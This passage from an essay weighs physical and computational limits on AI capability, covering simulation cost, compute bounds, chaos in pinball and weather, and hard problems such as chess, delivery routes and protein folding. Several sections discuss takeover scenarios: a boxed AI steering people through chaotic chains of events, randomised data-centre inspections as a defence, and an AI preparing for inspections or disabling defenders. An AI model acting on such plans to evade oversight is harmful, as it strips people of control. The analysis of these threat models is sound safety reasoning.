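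Premise 3 does not depend on how this argument is settled. An AI forecasting a storm can ignore neutrinos, because its simulation doesn't have to convince simulated physicists that it is real. Weather services produce useful forecasts, though only for a limited time ahead, by dividing the atmosphere into boxes roughly one to ten kilometres across. "Storm-resolving" models use boxes a few kilometres across, small enough to represent large thunderstorms. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) reports an AI model of this kind that covers the globe and runs on Nvidia's H100, an ordinary data-centre chip.

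A model that divides the Earth's surface into one-kilometre squares, stacks 100 layers on top of them, and stores ten 32-bit numbers for each box needs about 1.6×10^13 bits, or two terabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Each square is about 10^26 times as wide as the wavelength of Vazza's neutrino. The table compares this model with Vazza's three cases.

| What the computer represents | Finest detail | Bits | Least energy to write them once at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero |
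|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6×10^-35 m | 3.5×10^124 | 9×10^101 J |
| Earth | 1.6×10^-35 m | 10^75 | 3×10^52 J |
| Coarser Earth | 1.2×10^-23 m | 1.65×10^51 | 4×10^28 J |
| Atmosphere in a weather model | 1 km | 1.6×10^13 | 4×10^-10 J |

To argue that a dangerous AI would need one of the first three simulations, someone would have to name a harmful task for which a model like the one in the last row, or a somewhat finer one, is too crude. Such tasks may exist, but Vazza's calculation does not identify any.

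### The most a kilogram of matter could compute

The physical limits that rule out a perfect copy of the Earth still allow far more computing power than any existing machine has. Lloyd calculated the limit for an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. One kilogram has a mass-energy of 9×10^16 joules, for which the Margolus–Levitin bound gives a maximum of 5.4×10^50 operations per second.

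A laptop that reaches this limit is unlikely ever to be practical, because it would have to turn all its matter into energy and keep that energy under precise control. Lloyd compares the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in 10 billion operations, removing the errors would take about as much power as the Sun produces.

He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter, which has about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10^15 operations per second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. This machine would not have to explode, but reading its memory one bit at a time could take thousands of years. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the machine would also give off more than 100 times as much heat as the Earth receives in sunlight. It would have to use reversible operations almost entirely,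 or run much more slowly. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach these limits.

### How the brain compares

Nobody knows how much computing the brain does, partly because researchers disagree about what to count. One common method starts with synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Sharma estimates that the human cortex has between 10^14 and 10^15 of them. If each passes on a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds, there are 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Reproducing the effect of each signal might take between one and 100 arithmetic operations, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

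Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, finds that range plausible after consulting more than 30 experts. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and sees less than a one in ten chance that it would take more than 10^21. He adds that neuroscientists have no consensus. Copying a brain's workings could take much more computing power than matching what it can do. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a 2008 study gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30, depending on how much biological detail the copy has to include.

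Lloyd's 5×10^50 operations per second is between 5×10^33 and 5×10^37 times the brain estimates of 10^13 to 10^17. The comparison is not quite fair, because Lloyd counts simple changes of a bit, whereas the brain estimates count arithmetic on longer numbers. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Even on the generous assumption that one arithmetic operation takes a million of Lloyd's simple ones, the kilogram of ordinary matter would still be at least 10^17 times faster than the brain on the highest of the common estimates. It would be 10,000 times faster if matching the brain took 10^30 operations per second.

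These are limits on speed, not ability, but they answer one form of the argument from limits. Physics does not cap computing power near the level of the human brain, a cap that would keep machines from thinking much faster than people or in much greater numbers.

The gap is much smaller for computers that erase bits as they work, as ordinary computers do, because erasing a bit releases heat. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's principle allows that much power to erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second. If an arithmetic operation erases 1,000 bits, that is enough for 7×10^18 operations per second, which is only 70 times the highest of the common estimates for the brain, though 700,000 times the lowest. Evolution may therefore have come fairly close to the limit for irreversible computing at that power. But machines can be much larger than a brain and use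 far more power. A data centre drawing 200 megawatts uses as much as 10 million brains.

### How close today's chips are

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the H100 performs up to 1.4×10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 7×10^-13 joules, or 250 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. Sharma lists Nvidia's Rubin chip, from 2026, at about 2.5×10^13 operations per joule, which is 14 million times the limit per operation. Part of that improvement comes from less precise 4-bit numbers, and the figure is the manufacturer's peak rating.

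Here too, one arithmetic operation involves many erasures, so the gap is smaller for a single switch of a logic gate. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that one switch uses 1,000 to a million times the Landauer minimum. Counting the rest of the machine widens the gap. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the whole system's energy at 10 to 100 trillionths of a joule per operation, or 3 billion to 35 billion times the minimum, with much of it spent moving data to and from memory.

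Engineers cannot close most of this gap by refining the chips they make now. Random heat would too easily flip a switch that used only Landauer's minimum energy, so Ho and colleagues allow 10 to 100 times more. Chips also need energy to charge the wires between their transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could reach about 4.7×10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, some 200 times better than chips in 2023. The estimate is rough, since their range for the transistors alone runs from 3×10^14 to 10^18. Their central estimate is still about 200 times Rubin's listed figure. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports, chips would reach that estimate in about 16 years. Going further would take a different kind of hardware, such as reversible circuits, which engineers have so far built only on a small scale.

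More operations do not automatically make a machine more capable, and Lloyd's calculation does not cover the software it would need. An H100 already performs about 10^15 operations per second, which Carlsmith estimates is probably enough to match the brain. But he warns that a computer also needs enough memory, fast access to it and the right software, and that training a system takes far more computing than running it.

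Extra speed also helps much more on some tasks than on others. If a computer solves the bag problem by trying every selection, making it 10^33 times faster would let it handle only about 110 more items in the same time, because each added item doubles the work. A better method might add far more items than that without new hardware.

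## Pinball and the weather: limits on prediction

Some physical systems show *chaos*, which means that tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so detailed prediction fails after a limited time. More precise measurements help with forecasting these systems as little as a faster computer helps with solving the bag problem.

### How long a forecast lasts

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state of a chaotic system with a small error δ. On average the error grows in proportion to its own size, so after a time *t* it is about δe^(λ*t*). The number λ, called the *Lyapunov exponent*, measures how fast nearby states move apart. The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ units of time.

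The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the *prediction horizon*:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every day and the forecaster can tolerate an error 1,000 times the initial one, the horizon is about ten days. Measuring the starting state twice as precisely adds one day, and adding three days takes eight times the original precision. Unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of the laws would not change this. The rate at which errors grow is a property of the system, so it is the same for a human forecaster and an AI.

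Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives essentially this formula and also claims that an AI could not in general calculate its own prediction horizon, but supports this with only a proof sketch. Even if the claim is true, forecasters can estimate their horizon by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023) calculates the prediction horizon for a simplified pinball table. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A ball bounces without friction among three round disks of radius *R* = 2 centimetres, which stand in a triangle with gaps of *L* = 5 centimetres between them. Two shots start in the same direction, on paths a tiny distance *d* apart.

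1. The disk is curved, so the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. The difference is at least *d*/*R*.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles that difference. The paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the paths are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart, which is 5*d*.

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce, which makes λ about 1.6 per bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5^12, or 244 million. An initial error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits the centre of the next disk, the other misses it. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, because ln 1,000 divided by ln 5 is 4.3.

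Heninger says that quantum mechanics prevents any intelligence, however good its equipment, from predicting more than 12 bounces. That limit is too strict for a real pinball. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anything can have both a position and a speed, would allow a forecast of about 20 bounces for a ball weighing about 80 grams, as a real one does. In practice the atomic roughness of the metal would spoil the forecast sooner. The correction makes little difference to his argument, since predicting those extra bounces would require knowing the ball's position to within a few millionths of an atom's width.

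The example also shows how little room for improvement some tasks have. Someone who can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. A superintelligence with atom-scale instruments could predict 12, but it couldn't predict 50 however long it thought.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied chaotic system of practical importance. The usual estimate is that nobody can forecast it in detail more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this estimate to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

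In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think the limit might be absolute. In the formula above, the horizon grows without end, though very slowly, as the starting error shrinks. Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because small features change faster than large ones. An error in the position of one cloud soon spoils the forecast for the whole storm, and later for the weather system around it. Measuring smaller and smaller features therefore extends the forecast by less and less. If halving the size of the smallest measured feature added four days, the next halving two days and the next one day, all the halvings together could never add more than eight days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, though many people use the phrase for chaos of any kind.

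Later work has moved the limit only a little. Vonich and Hakim cite simulations with realistic storms in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. The climate scientist Ted Shepherd, interviewed in CORDIS's *How far ahead could we predict the weather?*, thinks Lorenz's two-week limit has "held up pretty well". Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, put the limit about one week beyond today's forecasts. They think forecasters can improve most in how they combine observations into an estimate of the starting state. For now, errors in that estimate limit forecasts more than the butterfly effect does, a point that Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* also makes.

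### How far AI forecasts reach

Conventional weather models solve equations for the motion of the air. Newer AI models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed weather. A neural network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that such models have beaten the best conventional ones in forecasts up to ten days ahead, while running 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

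Meteorologists often score a forecast by how well its departures from the seasonal average match the real ones. A perfect match scores 1, a forecast with no relation to the weather scores 0, and by convention a score above 0.6 counts as useful. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Huawei's Pangu-Weather model stays above 0.6 for 9.3 days when it forecasts large-scale pressure patterns in 24-hour steps. *GraphCast-Mamba* (2026) reports a correction to Google DeepMind's GraphCast model that cuts its typical temperature error on day ten from 2.67 to 2.41 degrees Celsius. Beyond about two weeks, though, AI models often fail. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year and found that some became numerically unstable, some drifted away from realistic weather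 and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

These models succeeded despite an earlier estimate, recalled by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, that forecasting from past data alone would take 10^30 years of records. The estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today and reads off what happened next, but people mistook it for a limit on all forecasting from past data. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, and 40 years of records turned out to be enough.

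But AI weather models are accurate partly because they leave out the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues showed this with a toy atmosphere that had 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small-scale motion. They trained one network on coarse data about the slow variables alone and another on the full data. The first network's Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow, was about eight times smaller than the toy atmosphere's, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times more accurate than the second network's. It had learned the average effect of the small motions without the rapid error growth they cause. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time, and so follows faster changes, gives useful forecasts for only two days.

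Small-scale errors still grow in the real atmosphere whether or not a model represents that growth, so the atmosphere hasn't become more predictable. A model that leaves the growth out may even make an AI overconfident. Chen and colleagues tested four AI models designed to give a range of possible outcomes. None reproduced the fast early growth of small-scale errors, although the test covered only one starting date.

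### Forecasting a month ahead with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim made the boldest challenge to the two-week limit. They tested whether GraphCast could have predicted the actual weather from a starting state close to the measured one. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and repeated the process. This reduced the error at day ten by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere. In a smaller set of 61 cases, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather, and the forecasts scored above 0.6 for 27.5 days.

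They concluded that some starting states allow skilful forecasts far beyond two weeks, and that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. They did not claim to have made a month-long forecast in advance, because their method requires data on the weather being predicted. Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, reported that other experts were cautious about the adjusted starting states.

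There are two good reasons to treat this result with caution. The 27.5 days lie inside the 32 days to which Vonich and Hakim had fitted the starting state, so they measured success on weather they had already used for the fitting. And when they gave the adjusted states from the 732 cases to Pangu-Weather, the error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Much of the adjustment had evidently compensated for GraphCast's faults.

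A follow-up study by the same researchers, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports this reading. Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the known weather. Over ten days this cut the error by 76%, nearly as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. So we can't tell from a good fit whether the error came from the original data or the model. They acknowledge that the procedure may have overfitted, matching one stretch of weather without correcting any real mistake, and that this "raises uncertainty" about their 30-day result.

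So the theoretical limit may be longer than two weeks, but nobody has shown how to use the extra time. To forecast the weather on a given day next month, an AI would have to find the right starting state without hindsight.

### Why a superintelligence would not be omniscient

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue more generally that machines may have little room to outperform humans at a task, either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nothing could do it well. Predicting the details of a chaotic system far ahead is a task of the second kind. Extra intelligence may help someone build better instruments and models, but the prediction horizon still grows only with the logarithm of the precision of those instruments and models.

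This conclusion rules out one kind of story about AI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives an example. People keep a powerful AI in a sealed box and talk to it. It makes a remark that causes one of them to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends as the AI intended. For the plan to work, the AI would have to foresee every link exactly. But each chaotic link magnifies any small error in the AI's prediction of the link before, and the AI can't correct anything after it makes the remark. After enough links, it could predict the outcome no better than anyone else.

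Nothing here shows that all dangerous plans are like this one. Chaos also limits what people can predict, and they still carry out long plans. To conclude that a smarter planner would do no better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting. Anyone who expects science to keep advancing will find that hard to believe. One would also have to rule out every way of controlling or avoiding chaotic systems.

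### Correcting instead of foreseeing

An agent that can observe a system and correct it does not need to predict far ahead. Suppose it measures the system's state at regular intervals τ, each time with error δ, and pushes the system back towards its target. By the next measurement, the error has grown to about δe^(λτ), and the next correction brings it back to about δ. If the pushes are strong and accurate enough, the error never exceeds about δe^(λτ), however long the process goes on.

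The error stays within the tolerance Δ as long as τ is no longer than the horizon *T*. The horizon that limited how far ahead the forecaster could predict now limits only how long the agent can go without observing the system. On Heninger's table, someone who locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about three bounces. If they could also nudge the ball back on course after every bounce, the error would stay near half a millimetre for 1,000 bounces. People do something similar when they balance a broom upright on one hand, which they can do without being able to predict which way it would fall an hour from now if left alone.

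A chaotic system can be easy to steer because small pushes have large effects. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that a controller can look for the places where nearby paths separate and focus on avoiding them, which takes much less precision than predicting the whole path. Some methods of control don't require observation. For example, a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot up and down fast enough can hold it upright.

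### Averages and safer plans

Many plans depend only on averages, which often stay predictable after the details have become unknowable. We can predict that Paris will be warmer in July than in January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given afternoon next July. In many chaotic systems, the starting state determines the order in which the possible states occur but has almost no effect on how often each one occurs in the long run. If you launched thousands of balls at Heninger's disks, you could not predict any one ball's path after 12 bounces, but you could measure what fraction escape at each bounce and use that to predict how many of the next thousand will escape at each bounce.

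Some weather forecasters now build this into their models. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere and ignore the fine detail. Five to six weeks ahead, it did better on several measures than the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model, trained on 10,000 years of simulated climate, that forecasts about as well as the centre's long-range system. Neither model can predict whether it will rain on a particular day next month.

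A planner can also avoid the chaotic steps. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and brings it back to them. They score most of their points where the ball's motion is predictable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a capable AI would likewise come up with plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

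The Allied landing in Normandy in 1944 combined several of these methods. The planners needed moonlight and a low tide near dawn. Astronomy let them calculate these long in advance, and only a few days in early June were suitable. They also needed a fairly calm sea, which nobody could forecast that far ahead. So they kept the fleet ready, which meant they needed a weather forecast good for only about a day. They postponed the landing by a day when forecasters warned of a storm, and went when the forecast improved.

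### Where chaos still limits an AI

These methods do not work everywhere. Feedback requires contact, and an agent that loses contact with a chaotic system for longer than the prediction horizon also loses control of it. This counts against plans in which an AI acts once and then waits, especially if secrecy prevents it from watching or intervening. Feedback also requires enough force. Meteorologists watch hurricanes constantly but cannot divert them, and neither could an AI with the same equipment. To stop a hurricane with a tiny push weeks earlier, the AI would have to predict the weather over those weeks to know when and how to push.

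In some systems, even averages can't be predicted. Heninger and Johnson describe chaos in which the odds change unpredictably, and systems that can settle into very different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. If a war or a financial panic is like this, an AI could still start one, but it might be unable to give even reliable probabilities for how it would end.

Opponents can deliberately make prediction harder. Heninger guesses that pinball designers release extra balls during a game to bring back the chaos that skilled players avoid. People defending themselves against an AI could similarly use dice or a random number generator to make some of their decisions, such as when to inspect a data centre. If the AI could not tamper with the source of randomness, it could not predict the inspections, however intelligent it was. Another commenter on the same LessWrong post adds that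 defenders who observe and respond quickly can cancel the effects of a small intervention, even if they are much less intelligent than whoever made it. An AI could still prepare for an inspection on any day, or try to stop the defenders from being able to respond.

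## Chess, delivery routes and protein folding: problems too hard to solve exactly

The rules of chess and the positions of the pieces provide all the information needed to work out whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer because finding it would take too much calculation. Problems like this support another version of the argument from limits, which relies on computational complexity, the study of how fast the amount of computation needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger.

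### The argument from complexity

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer, argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that most interesting problems get much harder as they grow. His examples are protein folding, the behaviour of drugs in the body and the design of new materials, which he says are still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could rapidly redesign itself into something godlike. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, concluded more mildly that people who work on the hardest mathematical problems need never worry about running out of work, because some of those problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers.

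Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, fills in the steps that would lead from remarks like these to a general conclusion about AI. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. Even the best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
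5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. Therefore AIs, even all of them together, will make little difference.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows, but thinks each of the first five steps is questionable or false.

The argument is tempting because faster computers help so little with some problems. Suppose a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps, as the bag problem does when a computer tries every selection. A million is about 2^20, so a computer a million times faster can increase *n* by only about 20 in the same time.

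But this depends on the computing time growing exponentially with *n*. If the time is proportional to *n*^3, a million times more computing is enough for an *n* 100 times larger. Naam says the fastest approximate methods in chemistry take time proportional to *n*^2, which he calls "far worse than linear". But with a million times more computing, a chemist using one of these methods could still study a system 1,000 times larger.

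### Chess and Go

Complexity theorists study how the difficulty of a problem grows with its size, so they consider chess on boards of *n* by *n* squares, with more pieces on bigger boards. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) reports that Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to decide who can win from a given position in this game grows exponentially with the size of the board. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. These results are more certain than the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast exact method, which nobody has proved. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, describe the chess and Go results as true lower bounds, meaning that every possible algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

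A huge number of possible moves would not by itself prove this. Fraenkel makes the point with nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A moderately large game of nim has more possible moves than chess but an easy winning strategy. The strategy is to write the pile sizes in binary, one above another, and always leave an even number of 1s in every column. Any player who can reach such a position will win.

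The difficulty of chess also depends on details of the rules. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete* (2026) explains that a suitable limit on the length of games moves generalised chess into an easier class of problems. The hardest problems in that class probably still have no fast solution, but nobody has proved this. A ban on repeating positions makes generalised chess harder.

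Despite this, machines play both games far better than any human. A chess program looks several moves ahead along lines of play that seem promising, then estimates which side is winning in the positions it reaches. Modern programs learn to make these estimates from millions of games. They do not solve chess, and the moves they choose are not guaranteed to be the best.

The theorems do not forbid this, because they concern ever larger boards and a real chessboard has 64 squares. In principle, a table listing the best move in every position would solve ordinary chess. It would need about 10^44 entries, and a table for Go would need about 10^170, far more than the 3.5×10^124 bits that Vazza calculated for the whole visible universe. Neither table can be built, because each would require too many physical resources.

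The theorems are also about the hardest positions. Mathematicians proved them by constructing positions in which the moves correspond to the steps of a computation, and these do not come up in normal play. Most importantly, the theorems are about perfect play, but to win, a player only needs to make better moves than an opponent who can't solve the game either. Myhrvold named chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes. Gwern points out that both games are hard in exactly the way that Myhrvold expected to protect mathematicians.

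Chess also shows how a small advantage can decide a contest. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had a peak rating of about 2882. Gwern gives 3358 for Komodo, a leading program in 2016. Under the rating formula, a player who is *d* points ahead can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, which for a lead of 476 points is 0.94. If we treat that as the chance of winning each game and ignore draws, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. The comparison is rough, because programs and people mostly earn their ratings against their own kind. But the program gets this result by choosing slightly better moves, again and again.

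Gwern also gives commercial examples, such as a shipping firm that earns only a few per cent on its revenue and would gain a large advantage by cutting another 1 or 2% from its costs. This counts against the claim that slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards, but it doesn't show that the better planner always wins. Chess players start with equal forces, whereas in a war or a market the worse planner may have far more money or people.

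### Delivery routes

A driver who has to find the shortest route that visits a list of places and returns home faces the travelling-salesman problem, which is NP-hard. Twenty-two cities allow about 2.6×10^19 tours. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would take 1,000 years to find the shortest one.

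That would be true if the laptop had to try every tour. In March 2025, William Cook of Waterloo and three colleagues finished calculating the shortest walk to 81,998 bars. The number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The walk takes 178 days, and they proved that no other order of visits would be even a second faster, based on estimated walking times.

The method has two parts. A heuristic looks for a short tour, and a separate calculation proves that no tour can be shorter than some lower bound:

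1. Give each link between two stops a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for a link that the tour uses and 0 for one that it doesn't. Fractions are allowed, as if half a salesman could take each of two roads.
2. Require the numbers on the links at each stop to add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. Finding the cheapest set of numbers that obeys this rule is fairly easy. Every real tour obeys it too, so the cheapest set cannot cost more than the best tour.
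3. Look for another rule that every real tour obeys but the current set of numbers breaks. For example, the links joining any group of stops to the rest must add up to at least 2. Add the new rule and solve again, which raises the lower bound.
4. When this stops helping, pick a link and split the problem into tours that use it and tours that don't. Calculate a lower bound for each half, and split again where necessary.

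If the lower bound reaches the length of the tour that the heuristic found, that tour is the shortest possible.

Most of the work goes into proving that a tour is the shortest possible. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes how Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the heuristic program, took less than an hour after receiving the data to find a tour 0.09% longer than the shortest possible. By the next day he had one that turned out to be the shortest, but proving it took three months and about 44 years of processor time, spread over many processors.

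The largest traveling salesman problem solved exactly has 85,900 points and comes from chip design at Bell Laboratories. The solution took about 136 processor-years in 2005 and 2006, according to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) explain how to verify the solution in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*.

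For still larger problems, researchers can get very close to the best answer without reaching it. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* reports the best results for a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world. The shortest tour so far, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is 7,515,756 kilometres long, 44 metres shorter than the previous record. The proven lower bound is 7,512,218 kilometres, so Nagata's tour is within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

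These results do not contradict the theory. P ≠ NP stands for the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast exact method. *P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size, and *NP* is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. If the belief is right, every exact method for the travelling-salesman problem becomes impractically slow on some large inputs. Cook writes in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem* that people usually take this to mean that nobody can solve realistic examples exactly, and that this reading ignores nearly 70 years of mathematical work.

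Size alone is a poor guide to how long an example will take, as the processor times for five large road-map problems show:

| Stops | Year solved | Approximate processor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 49,603 historic sites in the US | 2016 | 231 |
| 49,687 pubs in the UK | 2018 | 250 |
| 57,912 monuments in the Netherlands | 2021 | 97 |
| 40,426 shops in Japan | 2024 | 43 |
| 81,998 bars in South Korea | 2025 | 44 |

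The Korean problem was the largest but took about a fifth as long as the American one. The researchers had improved their method, though they say they can't tell whether they were also lucky with this example.

Better methods account for most of the long-run progress as well. The University of Waterloo records that the largest solved example had 49 cities in 1954. By 2006, the record was 85,900. If each extra city doubled the work and researchers had relied on faster computers alone, a trillionfold increase in computing power would have raised the record from 49 cities to only 89.

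Growth rates can also be a poor guide to actual running times. A method that takes 1.01^*n* steps is exponential, and one that takes *n*^5 is fast by the theorists' definition. For *n* = 1,000, the exponential method takes about 21,000 steps and the *n*^5 method takes 10^15. The exponential method becomes slower only when *n* exceeds about 4,200. Efficient code and specialised chips, which complexity theory deliberately ignores, can shift such comparisons by further orders of magnitude.

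### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. It folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find this shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 links could take three positions, there would be 3^100 shapes, or about 5×10^47. Yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

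Computer scientists have proved that folding is hard in simplified models. In the best-known model, the chain runs along the points of a cubic grid, with one amino acid at each point. Each amino acid either repels water or doesn't, and the best fold is the one that puts the most water-repelling pairs next to each other. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard. Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid that year.

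These proofs use specially designed chains whose best fold encodes the answer to another hard problem. Evolution, by contrast, has tended to favour chains that fold quickly and reliably, because a protein that took years to fold, or folded differently each time, would usually be useless or harmful. The proofs also concern a protein's most stable shape, which natural proteins don't always reach. For example, antithrombin, which helps to control blood clotting, works in a shape that is not its most stable one.

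Simulating a protein as it folds is not exponentially hard either, because the computation grows only in proportion to the folding time. It is still a lot of computation. Programs usually move the atoms forward by about 10^-15 seconds at a time, so a fold that takes a thousandth of a second needs about 10^12 steps. These programs use approximate forces, and Naam is right that solving the exact quantum equations is infeasible for all but very small systems.

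DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that learned to predict protein shapes from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had already worked out in laboratories. It does not try every shape or follow the atoms as they move. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's median score for placing amino acids near their true positions was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is considered comparable with a laboratory result. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

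AlphaFold still makes mistakes. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with laboratory measurements and reported that even some parts predicted with very high confidence were wrong. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 and 3 on proteins that switch between two different folds. The programs succeeded with about 35% of the proteins that had probably been in their training data, and with one of seven that had not. In 2025, Matthew Masters, Markus Lill and colleagues altered proteins so that a small molecule should no longer attach to them. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often still placed the molecule in its old position.

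These errors matter for drug design, and they suggest that the programs partly reproduce familiar structures instead of modelling the physics. But they are not evidence that NP-hardness has stopped progress. Real proteins switch folds without solving an intractable problem, so the more likely cause is a shortage of suitable examples or a flaw in the method. Critics can fairly reply that AlphaFold needed data from decades of laboratory work, and that a field without such data might offer no similar shortcut.

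### Human brains face the same theorems

Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, points out that P ≠ NP would limit all ordinary digital computation and might plausibly limit human brains as well, so it gives people no advantage over machines. To defeat humanity, he says, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that humans got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but would not guarantee one.

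People and machines can be subject to the same theorems and still be unevenly matched. Gwern imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to use them. Such an ant could perhaps work out everything about human civilisation, but no real ant will.

Brains also show that large effects are possible despite diminishing returns. Gwern notes that a human has about 86 billion nerve cells, 113 times as many as a cat, and suspects that each added cell contributed less than the one before, yet humans have remade the planet. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since much of humans' power comes from language and from knowledge built up over thousands of generations. But an AI could use that knowledge too, and its operators could copy the AI onto as many computers as they had.

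### When no good approximation exists

Critics could grant all of this and reply that chess, delivery routes and proteins are favourable cases. For some problems, theorists have proved that even a rough answer is hard to find. NP-hard problems differ greatly in this respect:

| Problem | What a fast method can guarantee on every input |
|---|---|
| Filling the bag with the most valuable items | A value within 1% of the best, or within any other chosen margin |
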